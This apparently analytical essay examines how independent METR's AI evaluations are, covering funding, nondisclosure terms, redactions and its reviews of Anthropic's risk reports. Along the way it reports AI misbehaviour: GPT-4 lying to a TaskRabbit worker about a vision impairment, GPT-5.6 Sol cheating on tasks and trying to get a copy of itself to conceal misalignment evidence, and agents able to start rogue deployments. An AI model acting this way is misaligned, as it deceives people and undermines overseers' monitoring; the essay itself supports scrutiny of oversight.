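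The two arrangements also overlap. SFF recommended $643,000 of Tallinn's money for Apollo in 2023 and another $315,000, nearly all from Moskovitz, in 2026. As published, Apollo's rule against outside grants covers the companies it evaluates but not their investors, so Apollo can depend on Anthropic's early backers as well as on fees from AI companies.

Public money could reduce both kinds of dependence. METR already receives support from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office. A government may also have a stake in the results if it wants its country's AI companies to succeed, but unlike a donor or a paid contractor, it can require a company to cooperate.

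## The terms and results of the evaluations

In 2022 and 2023, no law required OpenAI or Anthropic to let outsiders test their models, so ARC Evals worked on whatever terms the two companies would accept. Those terms limited what it could test and what it could tell the public.

### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals tested whether either model could gain resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down, and concluded that neither could. OpenAI reported the GPT-4 result in the model's system card, where a company describes how it tested a model and what it found.

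The system card also described a less comfortable episode in which GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI could have left this out, so including it is slight evidence that the company would not publish only good news.

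OpenAI also acknowledged the evaluation's technical limits, in a passage that *Clarifying METR's auditing role* later quoted. ARC had early access to several versions of GPT-4, but not to the one that OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune any of them. The released model could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge that version's dangerous abilities.

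So the reassuring result applied to weaker models than the one released to the public. The next evaluation report listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* after GPT-4 and Claude is on GPT-4o, nearly 17 months later, though the evaluators published other research in between.

### Why METR does not call the tests audits

In 2024 METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. An auditor normally has agreed access and a duty to report, but METR, then called ARC Evals, had neither. It worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to inform release decisions. METR added that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

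If ARC Evals had told OpenAI that GPT-4 could copy itself, OpenAI could have released the model anyway, and ARC Evals could not have warned the public without breaking its agreement. It had no right to disclose its findings, so it must have had each company's permission to publish the ones that appeared. However, having no role in release decisions may have reduced the pressure on the evaluators from the companies, because a bad result would not automatically have delayed a product.

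In the system card, OpenAI had described ARC's early access as part of its "expert red teaming efforts", in which specialists try to misuse a model to find its faults. It had not called the work an audit. The passage on the limits of ARC's work covered model versions and fine-tuning, including the fact that ARC had not tested the final GPT-4, but left out the contract, under which ARC would have needed permission to publish a worse result.

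METR acknowledged the resulting confusion about whether it was an auditor. It said its main aim was to develop evaluation methods that governments, companies or other testers could use, and that it did not have to be an auditor to do that. Its list of evaluation reports still includes the 2023 tests, with the arrangement described only as "Partnership".

### What OpenAI could block

METR later began to explain its terms in the reports themselves. It attached a "note on independence" to its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. In reply to a question online, Lucas Sato of METR said it had removed from that report some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had given OpenAI. He said none of these redactions affected the conclusions or the tone, but readers could not check that.

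By June 2026 METR had much better access than ARC Evals had in 2023. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. It could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also answered written questions about the model. But METR still worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

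METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's reviewers would look for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR said it had not changed any conclusion, or the tone, because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

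This power mattered because METR's own measurements did not settle the main question. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success, and METR did not trust either number. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were confidential, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion that depended on them.

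The text that OpenAI approved was unflattering. METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR took a fairly kind view of OpenAI's part in this, reasoning that a company able to catch and report such behaviour would probably notice more serious problems too. But METR also said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

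### The Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained more editorial freedom for a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

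The companies had no right to approve the report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could ask METR to remove it or to present it without the company's name. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective, and that some interesting supporting details had been left out without notice to readers.

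A company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth began the process and left, perhaps after seeing what METR had privately written about it. The option to leave gave METR a reason to keep each participant content until the end.

METR acknowledged that it depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this had influenced the design of the project as well as smaller decisions. Examples include the silent exit and a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or ability, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

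METR still stood by its conclusions. Its defence is partly reasonable, since a careful editor would cut a weak and irrelevant claim no matter whom it embarrassed. But METR had a reason to avoid offence when it judged how strong and relevant these claims were. Readers would need to know whether it cut weak claims that flattered the companies just as readily. They would also need to see some of the claims it dropped, which METR could perhaps show to a second evaluator in confidence.

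### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's criticism has grown over four of these reviews.

| Date of review | Subject | METR's view of Anthropic's case | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Mostly adequate, though overconfident in places | Low |
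| 8 May 2026 | Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Evidence inadequate | Very low |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Far from adequate for ruling it out | Probably low |
| 5 November 2026 | Automation of research by Anthropic's July 2026 models | Warning threshold plausibly crossed already | Low |

Anthropic supplied an unredacted text, internal documents and interviews with employees for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. It also judged Anthropic's redactions and found them reasonable. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime, though METR had also added new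 ones.

METR handled this better in May 2026, when it published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections. In the original, METR found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. Its agreement is more credible because much of the support came from outside Anthropic.

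The sharpest criticism came in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Barnes had led ARC Evals. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

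Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. They published the review five days after Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting much wider access to the company, so METR had more access to lose.

The November review went further in one respect, by disputing a point closer to a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, but still agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

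### What readers of a critical report cannot see

These reviews are good evidence of independence because they contain findings that Anthropic would not have chosen. But in all four, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk itself was low, and it may well have been right, especially about the weaker models. A finding that a model was too dangerous to use would be a harder test of whether METR would publish and whether a company would allow it.

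Readers also cannot tell from published criticism whether a company blocked another report, or whether there were problems the evaluators never had the chance to examine. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could criticise its argument but not search the company's records for evidence the report left out.

METR's confidentiality rules make such gaps hard to detect from outside. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but should avoid sweeping statements about what companies can do. METR also warns them against confirming that they do not have access to something, because a listener could infer what they do have access to. These precautions are sensible for people who hold commercial secrets, but they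 also mean that outsiders can infer almost nothing from the staff's silence.

One remedy is to publish more of the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own view, without relying on the evaluator's judgment on difficult questions. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents, added that openness would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring evaluators who were too friendly.

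Six weeks later METR fell well short of that standard, as it acknowledged. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was an improvement on 2023, when ARC Evals had no right to disclose its findings. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders had no way to choose between them.

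### Wider access and the promise of outside auditors

Three weeks before that assessment appeared, Anthropic had promised evaluators a stronger position. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received Anthropic equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) gives the fullest account of the publication terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

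Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already rejected that comparison in September, when Anthropic's chief executive first proposed embedded evaluators. Bank examiners work for a government, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building with some of them.

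The October terms partly address this criticism, since METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. However, they give METR no power over Anthropic's decisions, and the published terms do not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend on a company financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for this work, but the team doing it depends on Anthropic operationally because it uses the company's laptops, offices and internal tools.

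In September 2026, Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to the US government. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

Calling an evaluator an "auditor" will mean little if the contracts resemble those of 2023. An auditor would need enough access, a right and a duty to report its findings, and a formal role in release decisions to meet the standard METR applied to its own early work. An auditor at OpenAI would also be examining safety practices that Christiano now helps oversee.
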